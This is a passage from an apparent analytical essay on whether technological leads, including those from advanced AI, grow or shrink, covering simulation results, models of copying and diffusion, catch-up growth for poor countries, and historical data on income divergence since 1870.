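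A shortage of hardware weakens this loop but can create another. Deployment can then grow only as fast as hardware, and the leader can spend its higher income on more of it. Let μ (mu) be the effect of the income gap on the growth of the hardware gap. With quick investment and decay rates of 0.2 for technology and hardware, Sytsma's condition for a growing lead becomes

μ > 0.04/(β + 0.2)

μ has to exceed 0.033 if β is 1, and 0.1 if β is 0.2. The highest value of μ in the simulations is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime effort costing 10% of national output a year.

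### Results of the simulations

Because nobody knows these constants, Sytsma simulated 4,000 cases, each covering 20 years, and drew the constants uniformly at random from wide ranges: 0 to 1 for β and ρ, −0.36 to −0.09 for λ_z, and −0.30 to 0.50 for λ_x. Half of the simulations assumed that investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, and half that it responds slowly.

About 21% of the cases converged. In about 51%, the leader reached at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. The other 28% diverged slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's at the end.

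Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 42% to 60% but barely changed how many cases converged. This is expected, because in the equations the constants determine whether a lead grows and its starting size determines how soon it becomes large. Slow investment also delayed the gaps more often than it prevented them.

Of the 2,024 cases with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ_x, meaning self-reinforcing technology. These cases took about 10 years on average to reach that gap. In 80 of the other 82, the main cause was reinvestment in hardware, and in the remaining two it was the loop between technology and deployment. That loop is rarely the main cause because hardware tends to run short first, even though the loop's threshold is often met. With decay rates of 0.2, about 83% of random pairs of β and ρ exceed the threshold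 of 0.04.

### How far the results depend on the ranges

λ_x is sampled from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. This choice of range makes technology reinforce itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 cases. A positive λ_x always makes the lead grow when the other constants are within their sampled ranges, so at most about 37.5% of the cases could have converged.

About 78% of the cases with a positive λ_x reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the remaining 1,500 or so. Readers can use these proportions to estimate how the results would change if self-reinforcing technology were less likely than the sampling assumed.

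| Chance of self-reinforcing technology | Cases with a hundredfold gap | Proportion of these with self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5%, as sampled | 51% | 96% |
| 25% | 24% | 83% |
| 10% | 13% | 61% |
| 0% | 5% | none |

The headline result therefore depends mostly on the range chosen for one constant. Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to explore possible outcomes under deep uncertainty, not as a forecast, and the 51% is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. Within this model, self-reinforcing technology usually leads to extreme gaps, which are uncommon without it.

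The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after diffusion. The speed-up adds three times the current rate, so the result is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5.

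This calculation produces a difference between two growth rates, which would add about 0.5 to the log gap each year. In the model, however, the log gap grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its current size. The two rates are equal only when the log gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model's rate is lower when the gap is smaller than that and higher when it is larger. A constant difference in growth rates of 0.5 a year would also produce a hundredfold gap in about nine years, so extreme outcomes do not depend on multiplying 0.5 by the gap. But the calculation does not show that a growing lead increases the leader's growth advantage. Showing that would require measurements of feedback in AI research.

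The model also keeps λ_x and the other constants fixed however large the gap becomes. But a follower that is far behind may have more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, although Davidson's argument from trade suggests that these could decide which side grows faster.

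### Acting after a fivefold lead

Sytsma also tested whether two packages of interventions could prevent the hundredfold gaps. Each package began when the leader first had five times the follower's income and lasted until the end of the 20 years. Full-stack denial represents tight controls on advanced chips combined with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. Ecosystem containment represents measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many hundredfold gaps each package prevented within the 20 years.

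| Intervention | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 6.9 years without it. The results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 cases.

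The two columns differ partly because of how large Sytsma made the interventions. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, and the positive values run up to 0.50, so it makes λ_x negative in only the lowest 12% of that range. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would do better in the model, though such a policy may not exist. Containment does not change λ_x, so it cannot remove the cause of divergence when technology reinforces itself.

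Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its force. The evidence for this is stronger when technology reinforces itself, because strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it begins early but 12% if it begins after a fivefold lead. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. If denial begins after a fivefold lead in that case, strong denial prevents three times the share of hundredfold gaps that weak denial does.

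## Copying from the leader and the cost of sharing

In Sandberg's equation and in Bouchaud and Mézard's, every group, including the leader, moves towards the average. Catching up is usually more one-sided, because a follower learns what the leader knows but teaches the leader little. How far behind the follower remains depends on how fast the frontier (the highest capability any group has reached) is moving, and on what each side gives up when the follower copies.

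### Transfer and copying

Sandberg's cost of sharing, m, is 1 for a transfer, such as the gift of a machine, and 0 for a free copy, such as a copy of a computer program.

Suppose a leader has a capability of 100 and a follower has 50. If the leader transfers 10 units to the follower, they have 90 and 60, a ratio of 1.5. If the follower instead gains 10 units by copying, they have 100 and 60, a ratio of 1.67. A transfer therefore narrows the ratio more for each unit the follower gains. But it only moves existing capability, so it would make the groups equal at 75 each, whereas copying could bring both to 100.

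Many technologies combine the two. Anyone can copy the design of a robot, but somebody has to pay for each robot.

### Closing a fraction of the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed an early model of catching up. They argued that educated managers adopt new techniques sooner, and cited evidence that better-educated American farmers had tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They conceded that some of this correlation may be spurious, because some educated farmers come from prosperous and progressive farming families.

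Let F be the frontier, which grows at the rate g, and let Y be the follower's capability. Each year the follower closes a fraction c of the gap:

Y′ = c(F − Y)

In Nelson and Phelps's version, F is the technology that would be in use if new techniques spread instantly, and c rises with education. For countries, F can be the leading country's level.

Let x be the follower's capability as a fraction of the frontier, Y/F. Copying raises x by c(1 − x) a year, and the growth of the frontier lowers it by gx. The two cancel when

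x = c/(c + g)

If the follower closes 5% of its gap with the frontier each year and the frontier grows at 2% a year, the follower settles at 71% of the frontier's level. If the frontier grows at 20% a year, the follower settles at 20%. In both cases the follower ends up growing as fast as the leader, so the ratio between them stops changing while the absolute gap keeps growing at the frontier's growth rate.

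Faster growth at the frontier therefore leaves the follower relatively further behind, even though the follower also grows faster. Suppose the frontier's growth jumps from 2% to 20% a year when the follower is at 71% of the frontier's level. Five years later the follower is at 35% and growing at about 9% a year, more than four times its earlier rate. After ten years it is at 24%.

The ability to copy also becomes more valuable when the frontier grows quickly. Doubling c from 5% to 10% raises the follower's long-run capability by 17% if the frontier grows at 2%, but by 67% if it grows at 20%. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the return to education is likewise greater the faster technology advances.

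The follower in this model invents nothing. If it also grew at a rate k by its own efforts, it would settle at c/(c + g − k) of the frontier. With c at 5%, g at 2% and k at 1%, that is 83%, compared with 71% when it only copies. If k equals g, it catches up completely. A lasting gap therefore requires the leader to invent faster, not just to have started earlier.

### Followers too weak to copy

Nelson and Phelps's equation is generous to a follower that is far behind. A follower at 1% of the frontier closes 5% of an enormous gap each year, which multiplies its capability almost sixfold. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare it with a logistic version, in which weak followers copy less. The amount copied is multiplied by x, the follower's level relative to the frontier:

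Y′ = c(F − Y)·(Y/F)

Dividing by Y gives the follower's growth rate, c(1 − x). This rate rises as the follower falls further behind, but it never exceeds c. If c is above g, the follower settles at 1 − g/c of the leader's level. With c at 5% and g at 2%, that is 60%. If c is below g, the follower grows more slowly than the leader however wide the gap, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's grows without limit. With c still at 5% and g at 20%, the follower's level relative to the leader's eventually halves every 4.6 years.

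The same country can therefore keep up with a frontier that grows slowly but fall further and further behind one that grows fast. In a 2003 working paper, Benhabib and Spiegel fitted an equation that allows for both versions to data on productivity growth across countries from 1960 to 1995. The results support the logistic version, in which a country with too little human capital may have slower productivity growth than the leader. The frontier grew slowly in those decades compared with the rates some people expect from advanced AI, so the data cannot show directly how many countries would fall below the threshold if growth accelerated.

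Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, obtain a similar threshold from investment instead of copying. An activity in their model needs many capabilities, such as specialised skills, and each one multiplies output by

1 − q(1 − r)

Here q is how strongly the activity needs the capability and r is how much of it the economy has, both between 0 and 1. An economy with half of each of ten capabilities produces 35% of the maximum if q is 0.2 for all of them, but only 0.1% if q is 1. Capability rises fastest in the economies that have least of it when an activity is undemanding, but in economies that already have some when the activity is demanding enough. International trade data and industry data from the United States and Brazil are broadly consistent with this, since complex activities tended to grow faster in more complex economies. Whether a group can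 catch up may therefore depend on the technology as well as on the group.

### A fixed lag

In a simpler model, also from Nelson and Phelps, the follower reaches every level of the frontier L years after the leader. The follower's capability is then Y(t) = F(t − L). If the frontier grows at a constant rate g, the ratio of the leader to the follower is

F(t)/F(t − L) = exp(gL)

If the growth rate varies, the ratio of leader to follower is the factor by which the leader has grown during the last L years, where L is the follower's lag. If one AI developer is four months behind another and capability doubles every six months, the leader has 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times the follower's capability. If capability doubles every month, the leader has 2^4, or 16, times as much. The lag is four months in both cases, but the leader's share of their combined capability is 61% in the first and 94% in the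 second. To keep the ratio at 1.6 with monthly doubling, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 20 days.

If the leader's growth slows, the ratio between leader and follower narrows within L years. If the leader stops growing, the follower catches up after L years.

The following table compares the three models, with constants chosen so that the follower is at 71% of the frontier in each when growth is 2% a year.

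| Growth of the frontier | Closing 5% of the gap a year | Logistic version with c at 7% | Fixed lag of 16.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 5% a year | 50% | 29% | 43% |
| 10% a year | 33% | falls towards zero | 19% |
| 20% a year | 20% | falls towards zero | 3% |

Data from a period of steady 2% growth could not tell these models apart, yet they disagree widely about what happens if growth accelerates.

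The first and last columns differ because the lag in the first is not fixed. A follower at 71% of a frontier that grows at 2% a year is 16.8 years behind, while one at 20% of a frontier that grows at 20% a year is only 8 years behind. Nelson and Phelps preferred the version with the variable lag because they thought the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. A larger gap makes copying more profitable, so followers should copy faster. However, no amount of profit can shorten some delays, such as the time it takes to train engineers or build a power station, and these are an argument for the fixed lag.

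### How copying shapes the distribution

When there are many groups, each can copy from any group ahead of it. *Four Models of Knowledge Diffusion and Growth* (Luttmer, 2015) describes a large population of producers in which each producer meets a randomly chosen other at a yearly rate β (beta, here the copying rate) and adopts the other's technology if it is better.

Consider the few producers above some very high level y. Almost everybody is below y and has a chance of meeting one of them, so the fraction above y grows at the rate β. Now suppose that the distribution has a Pareto tail with exponent ζ and that productivity grows at the rate g throughout. The fraction above y then grows at the rate ζg. The two must be equal, so

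ζ = β/g

With copying at 6% a year and growth at 3%, the exponent is 2.

In this model nobody invents anything, and growth consists entirely of learning from producers who were already ahead at the start. The initial distribution fixes the tail parameter ζ, and growth is β/ζ. Doubling the copying rate β therefore doubles growth but leaves the tail unchanged.

Growth can continue forever only because the tail of the initial distribution has no upper end. Any finite set of groups has a best technology, and copying stops when everybody has it. If 1% of producers have the best technology and β is 10%, half of all producers have it after 46 years and 99% after 92. Copying without invention would therefore end in equality among countries or AI developers.

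Luttmer then adds individual discoveries, which change the logarithm of each producer's productivity by a random amount with a yearly standard deviation σ. Producers copy the lucky ones and abandon the results of their own bad luck, so productivity grows even if discoveries are as often harmful as helpful. If the initial distribution has an upper limit, growth settles at σ√(2β) above what producers achieve on average by themselves, and the tail exponent at

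ζ = √(2β)/σ

| Copying rate (β) | Size of random discoveries (σ) | Growth due to copying | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10% | 2% a year | 2 |
| 8% a year | 10% | 4% a year | 4 |
| 2% a year | 20% | 4% a year | 1 |
| 8% a year | 20% | 8% a year | 2 |

Here faster copying thins the tail and raises growth. Larger random discoveries also raise growth, but they make the tail heavier. Fast growth can therefore accompany either high or low inequality, depending on which of the two causes it.

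Growth can continue even if the leaders share nothing. In another of Luttmer's models, producers who fall too far behind drop out, and newcomers start only slightly ahead of the level at which the others quit. Nobody learns from the leaders, but some newcomers rise from there to the top through their own lucky discoveries.

In Luttmer's model, producers copy whenever they have the chance. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2017), in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, let a firm choose to keep its technology, pay to replace it with one drawn at random from those in use, or spend money on innovation. Innovation works only while the firm is in a creative phase, and these phases begin and end at random.

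The least productive firms adopt, because a technology drawn at random is likely to be better than their own. The most productive firms would probably draw a worse one, so they innovate heavily. Firms in the middle innovate a little when they can and fall back when they cannot. The authors write that "innovation stretches the distribution, while adoption compresses it". The distribution typically looks like a Pareto distribution cut off at the frontier, so the best firm's productivity is a finite multiple of the average. Lower adoption costs narrow the range from below, and lower innovation costs widen it from above.

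### Three costs of sharing

Sandberg's m covers only what the sender gives up. Sharing also costs the receiver something, and it can cost the sender its lead.

The sender's main cost is skilled people's time. Software costs almost nothing to send, but explaining how to run a chemical plant takes engineers away from other work. Luttmer includes this limit in one version of his model, where each teacher can instruct only one student at a time. Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, measured the cost of transmitting and absorbing the know-how that does not come with the equipment. In 26 international projects in chemicals, petroleum refining and machinery, this cost averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. The figure combines both sides' expenses, so it is not an estimate of m. It does show that the cost of sharing know-how was substantial, even when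 the sender wanted the project to succeed.

The receiver still bears a cost when the sender does not help. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 product innovations in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it had cost the innovator, and took about 70% as long.

When progress speeds up, the leader's relative advantage depends on the ratio of imitation time to innovation time. Suppose that each generation of a product is twice as capable as the last and that a follower needs 70% as long to copy a generation as the leader needs to develop one. The follower is then 0.7 generations behind, which makes the leader about 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as capable, whether a generation takes three years or three weeks. Faster growth increases the leader's relative advantage only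 if copying speeds up less than invention does. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether this would happen, and measurements of products from before 1981 cannot settle the question for research done by AI systems.

Copying reduces the leader's strategic advantage. If the follower in the first example rises from 50 to 80 by copying, the leader still has 100, but its ratio to the follower falls from 2 to 1.25 and its share of the total falls from 67% to 56%. This may hurt the leader a great deal if it competes with the follower for customers, territory or influence, but not if it cares only about its own capability.

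### Whether cheaper sharing narrows the differences

If groups can choose how much to share, the effect of cheaper sharing depends on which of the three costs falls.

The ratios should narrow when sharing a given amount takes less of the sender's capability. If groups devote a fixed fraction of their capability to sharing, halving m doubles the mixing rate, as shown earlier.

Making technology cheaper to copy also narrows the gaps between leaders and followers, but it can weaken the incentive to invent. In Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti's model, firms know they may later adopt other firms' technology. The easier adoption is, the less they lose by falling behind, so they spend less on innovation and growth slows. Suppose that in Nelson and Phelps's equation, easier copying raises c, the share of the gap that the follower closes each year, from 5% to 10%, but lowers the frontier's growth from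 4% to 3%. The follower eventually rises from 56% of the frontier to 77%. After about 32 years, however, it has less technology than it would have had if copying had stayed difficult, because the frontier has grown more slowly. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real size of the effect has to be measured.

Licensing can reverse the effect of easier adoption on growth. If adopters have to pay the firm whose technology they use, easier adoption leads to more licensing, which makes innovation more profitable. Benhabib and colleagues find that growth then rises. The effect on the spread of the distribution is less clear, because more innovation widens it while more adoption narrows it.

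Licence fees may not be enough to make sharing worthwhile for the leader when groups compete for something fixed. Suppose a leader with a capability of 100 and a follower with 50 divide a market worth 150 in proportion to their capabilities, so the leader earns 100 and the follower 50. If the follower raises its capability to 80 by copying, the leader earns 83 and the follower 67. The follower gains what the leader loses, so it could at most pay the leader back, and if learning costs it anything, no fee makes both of them better off. A deal is possible only if sharing enlarges the market by more than the cost of learning. Two firms that sell a new product often enlarge its market, but shares of power always add up to 100%, so a leader that cares mainly about power over the follower has little reason to sell its technology, however cheap it becomes to send.

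When copying becomes easier, more technology leaks out without the leader's consent, but the leader also has more reason to hide it. Differences between groups narrow if the leaks have the larger effect and widen if the secrecy does. If leaders share with allies and withhold from rivals, they may narrow the gap with their allies while widening the gap with their rivals, as in the earlier example of two clubs.

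Technological differences may persist even when copying is free and nobody opposes it. *Cellular automata for the spreading of technologies in socio-economic systems* (Kun, Kocsis and Farkas, 2007) simulates users on a square grid who can freely switch to the technology of any of their four neighbours. A mismatch between neighbours puts both at a disadvantage, which is r times as large for the less advanced user. When r is 4, the best technology takes over the whole grid. When r is 2, almost everybody ends up with the same fairly advanced technology, but not the best one. When r is 1, being ahead brings no advantage and the grid freezes into clusters at different levels. The standard deviation of these levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.29 to 0.12 and then stays there. The model applies best to communication technologies, since a better weapon or factory is useful whatever the neighbours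 have.

### Poor countries after advanced AI

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), centres on the fixed lag. It assumes that AI accelerates growth in frontier economies and that poor countries receive the same boost after a delay. The gap between them then widens for as long as growth is accelerating.

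In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note to the essay, Latham-Proença (2026) derives the delay from the cost of machines. Firms give each task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year and does one person's work saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. Expensive credit, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers also make machines less attractive in poor countries.

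If the cost of machines halves every h years, a country where machines are R times less competitive with workers than at the frontier automates each task

L = h·log₂R

years later. With h at three years and R at 10, the lag is about ten years. R is smaller than the difference in wages suggests, because what matters is the cost of labour per task. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also process fewer accounts.

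In the central scenario, frontier growth rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years as machines take over all tasks, and poor countries follow ten years later. Once both have the full boost of 16 percentage points, the delay has left incomes in poor countries about five times lower (exp(0.16 × 10)) than the same countries would have had without it. Britain's income per person is now about 25 times Mali's. With the note's ordinary growth rates of 2% for the frontier and 2.5% for poor countries, the scenario would raise that ratio to roughly 110.

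Poor countries would still become much richer. On the same settings, their average income would grow from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 if the boost arrived at once. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the lag at $42.6 trillion in present income, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

Some of the inputs behind these figures are much better supported than others. The 18% comes from another study's scenario of full automation, and Latham-Proença says it is neither an empirical estimate nor a precise forecast. He has no useful estimate of how many tasks machines will eventually perform. The ten-year lag is based on historical data on how long earlier technologies took to be adopted. The table shows the factor by which the delay lowers incomes under other assumptions.

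| Share of human tasks automated | Final growth at the frontier | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |

Many forecasters expect much less growth than is shown in any row of the table. The essay cites a survey in which AI experts forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly. If AI raised growth by three percentage points, getting that boost ten years late would lower incomes by a factor of only 1.35. Coefficient Giving also concedes that its argument matters much less if robots cannot do most physical work, since poor countries could then specialise in that work.

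The lag may also depend on the pace of progress. Under the note's formula, if AI made the cost of machines halve every year instead of every three, a tenfold disadvantage would cause a delay of 3.3 years instead of ten, and the final gap would be 1.7 instead of five. But the formula covers only the time until a machine becomes profitable. Firms also need time to install machines and reorganise around them, and that part of the delay may not shrink.

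If the boost lasts beyond the 25 years, the gap stays at about five, because nothing in the model closes it. If the boost fades, poor countries keep theirs ten years longer than rich countries do and catch up. If growth at the frontier keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Poor countries could catch up while growth stays high only if that growth came from ideas they can copy for free. Coefficient Giving doubts that it would, because it expects the gains from AI to depend on machines, which are expensive and have owners.

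Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought that even a fixed lag was too optimistic. Many poor countries have still not fully adopted electricity, so he thinks they have often failed to complete the frontier's path rather than completing it late. AI might also automate the low-wage work through which earlier followers earned the money to invest. Coefficient Giving agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic. If machines took over all human tasks at the frontier but only 75% of them in poor countries, growth would settle at 18% a year at the frontier and 12.1% in poor countries. The ratio of frontier incomes to poor-country incomes would then keep growing, doubling about every 12 years, much as it keeps growing for a follower below the threshold in the logistic model.

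## Evidence from countries and firms

The models in the previous sections give similar predictions over a few decades but very different ones over a century, so long-term records are the best test of them. Economists have compiled such records of countries' incomes and firms' sizes. The studies of countries compare income per head, which measures how productive a country is but not how large it is.

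### Incomes per head since 1870

Most poor countries have no income statistics from the 19th century, so Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated the lowest income that any country could have had. His figure was $250 per person a year in 1985 prices, adjusted for the lower cost of living in poor countries. The lowest five-year average in the modern data was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. He estimated that at $250, people would eat about 1,600 calories a day, a level rarely recorded outside famines and other disasters, and so many children would die that the population would shrink.

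This lower limit is enough to show that incomes diverged. American income per head grew more than fourfold between 1870 and 1960. In 1960, 42 of the 125 countries with data had incomes below $1,000, which is four times the $250 limit, so they must all have grown more slowly than the United States. Pritchett then worked backwards from 1960 incomes to estimate the whole distribution in 1870.

| | 1870 | 1960 | 1990 |
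|---|---|---|---|
| Income of the richest country relative to the poorest | 8.7 | 38.5 | 45.2 |
| Average of 17 rich countries relative to the average of the others | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Log spread, all countries | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Log spread, the 17 rich countries | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 (in 1994) |

Pritchett treats the United States as the richest country throughout, but in his figures Australia was richer in 1870, with an income of $3,192 per head. If Australia is used for 1870, the ratio of income per head between the richest and poorest countries starts at 12.8 and rises 3.5-fold instead of fivefold.

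According to Pritchett, the average absolute gap in income between the richest country and the others grew from $1,286 to about $12,000. American income grew 8.8-fold over the same period, so the gap would have reached about $11,250 even if every country had grown at the American rate. The wider absolute gap is therefore almost no evidence that poor countries fell behind, but the ratio and the log spread show that they did.

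The log spread also gives a rough test of whether luck or lasting differences drove the divergence. Its square rises at a steady rate under luck but at an increasing rate under lasting differences. Based on the increase up to 1960, the log spread in 1990 should have been 0.97 if luck were the only cause and 1.08 if lasting differences were. The actual figure was 1.06, which is closer to the second prediction. This is only slight evidence, because the 1870 figure of 0.51 is calculated rather than measured. Another of Pritchett's methods gives 0.64 for 1870, which changes the predictions for 1990 to 0.95 and 1.03.

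Incomes converged among the 17 rich countries. Their log spread fell by about 0.5% a year before 1960 and 2.6% a year afterwards, much as it would if they shared technology mainly with each other. Sandberg had suggested that cohesive groups of leaders might behave this way. Pritchett warns that convergence in this sample is almost a tautology, because countries that are rich today either were already rich in 1870 or have caught up since. The sample leaves out countries such as Argentina, which went from relative riches to poverty.

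Hyperbolic growth is a poor fit for the United States, the leading country. Pritchett fitted a constant growth rate to American income per head from 1870 to 1929 and extended it to 1994, and the prediction was only 10% off. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to income, it would have increased almost ninefold by 1990.

The distribution of income per head doesn't have a Pareto tail either. In 1990 the United States had about three times the average income of the other countries. If incomes in 100 countries followed a lognormal distribution with a log spread of 1.06, the richest country would typically have around eight times the average. The actual upper tail is thinner than a lognormal one because the rich countries are bunched near the top.

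### Two peaks and the later convergence

In 1993 the economist Danny Quah estimated how often countries moved from one income class to another and projected these movements forward. In his projection, the middle of the distribution thinned out, leaving one peak of poor countries and one of rich countries. A lognormal distribution has a single peak, and so does the settled distribution in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. From the logistic model of copying, one would expect two peaks, because only followers above a threshold keep up with the leader.

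The trend has since changed. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, tested whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones, without adjusting for differences in education, policy or anything else. They used three standard datasets and left out oil producers and countries with fewer than a million people. For periods starting before 1995 and ending in 2018 or 2019, they found divergence or no clear pattern. For later starting dates, poor countries grew significantly faster in all three datasets. For example, American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

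| Decade | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1970s | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 1980s | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1990s | 1.3% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2000s | 3.3% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 2010s | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

These are average yearly growth rates of income per head. They changed mainly because growth in poor countries sped up, although growth in rich countries also slowed by about half a percentage point. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth over the decade fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in both the 2000s and the 2010s.

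Convergence has been very slow. Each year between 2000 and 2019, countries closed about 0.4% of the gap between their income and its long-run level, measured in logarithms. At this rate, closing half of the gap takes about 170 years. At the rate of about 2% a year that economists usually find among advanced economies, it would take 35 years.

Convergence this slow barely narrows the distribution, since new shocks keep widening it. Suppose the log spread starts at 1.06 and each country's income receives an independent random shock of 5% a year. After 20 years of convergence at 0.4% a year, the log spread is still 1.00. Patel and colleagues likewise find no meaningful fall in the overall spread. A poor country can thus grow faster than a rich one for two decades while relative inequality among all countries hardly changes.

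Patel and colleagues also argue that middle-income countries have grown fastest since the mid-1980s, which would contradict the idea that the middle is thinning. However, they average growth from each starting year to 2019, and the figures by decade are less consistent. Middle-income countries grew more slowly than low-income countries in the 1990s and at the same rate in the 2010s, so their advantage comes mostly from the 2000s.

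Regional differences suggest that a threshold still matters. When Patel and colleagues leave out sub-Saharan Africa, the estimated rate of convergence rises by about 0.75 percentage points, and when they leave out Asia, it falls. They quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thinks some countries have a mysterious "it" that lets them use the world's backlog of technology, and that the number of such countries is growing. On this view, the threshold in the logistic model is real, and more countries have crossed it.

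Kremer, Willis and You, in parallel work cited by Patel and colleagues, date the change earlier. They find a trend towards convergence since the 1960s and link it to large changes in policies and institutions.

Convergence had already weakened before the Covid-19 pandemic. In Patel and colleagues' data, which end in 2019, low-income countries outgrew high-income countries by 1.5 percentage points in the 2000s but by only 0.65 in the 2010s. Patel and colleagues do not know what caused the convergence, though they mention cheap finance and Chinese growth as possibilities, and they warn against taking it for granted.

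### Whether growth rates persist

In 1993 Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers tested something close to the exponential map's main assumption, that growth rates last. According to Patel and colleagues, the 1993 paper found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next. Education and investment were far more persistent, so Easterly and his colleagues concluded that shocks explained much of the difference in growth between countries.

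The effect of a low correlation depends on how long it lasts. Let s be the standard deviation of countries' average yearly growth within a decade, and suppose that the correlation between any two decades is ρ (rho), however far apart they are. The squared log spread after n decades is then

(10s)²·[n + n(n − 1)ρ]

The first term in the brackets comes from luck, and the second from the part of growth that persists. Because the second rises with the square of time, it eventually becomes the larger of the two even if ρ is small. But if the correlation fades, so that it is 0.2 between neighbouring decades, 0.04 between decades two apart and so on, the spread grows much as it would from luck alone. The table assumes equal starting points and an illustrative s of 2 percentage points.

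| Persistence of growth | Log spread after 100 years | Log spread after 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Correlation of 0.2 that fades | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of 0.2 that lasts | 1.06 | 3.8 |
| Complete, as in the exponential map | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Projecting one decade's growth differences forward therefore greatly overstates the future spread. But luck may not be the only cause of these differences, even though the correlation between neighbouring decades is low. A small lasting difference in growth rates would be hard to detect in two decades of data and would still matter over a century.

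Growth rates also change when countries catch up with richer ones. According to Pritchett, Japan's income per head grew at 1.9% a year from 1870 to 1960, 6.3% from 1960 to 1980 and 2.9% from 1980 to 1994. Models in which followers copy leaders produce a slowdown like the one after 1980.

Patel and colleagues update this evidence, but they compare growth between neighbouring years instead of decades. In the 1960s, growth was most persistent in rich countries. It has since become much less persistent in both rich and poor countries and is now most persistent in middle-income ones. They write in their abstract that growth in the developing world has become more persistent, but their detailed results support this only for middle-income countries. Growth in poor countries did become less volatile.

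The evidence for countries lies between the exponential map and pure luck. Growth rates differ for long enough for incomes to diverge, but too few countries keep their positions for the map to forecast well over a century.

### Adoption lags and intensity of use

Followers can lag by adopting a technology late or by using little of it once they have it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated these two lags using data from 139 countries on 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet.

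For each technology and country, Comin and Mestieri plotted how use of the technology grew over time, measured, for example, by the number of telephone lines relative to national output. The curves have roughly the same shape everywhere. A curve further to the right means the country adopted the technology later, and one that levels off lower means the country uses it less intensively. They estimated both shifts and kept the 65% of adoption lags that were plausible and precise. They then compared 17 Western countries (a group that includes Japan) with the rest of the world. The table shows the values implied by their fitted trends.

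| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in adoption lags shrank from about 42 years to 3, while the difference in intensity widened. Individual technologies and countries vary widely around these trends, and the time trend explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

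To estimate the effect on incomes, Comin and Mestieri put the trends into a growth model in which the frontier's growth rate rises from 0.2% to 2% a year at the start of the industrial revolution. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of Western to non-Western income rises 2.95-fold in the model, compared with 3.9-fold in the historical data. They describe this as 75% of the divergence, but it is about 80% when measured in logarithms, which suit a ratio better.

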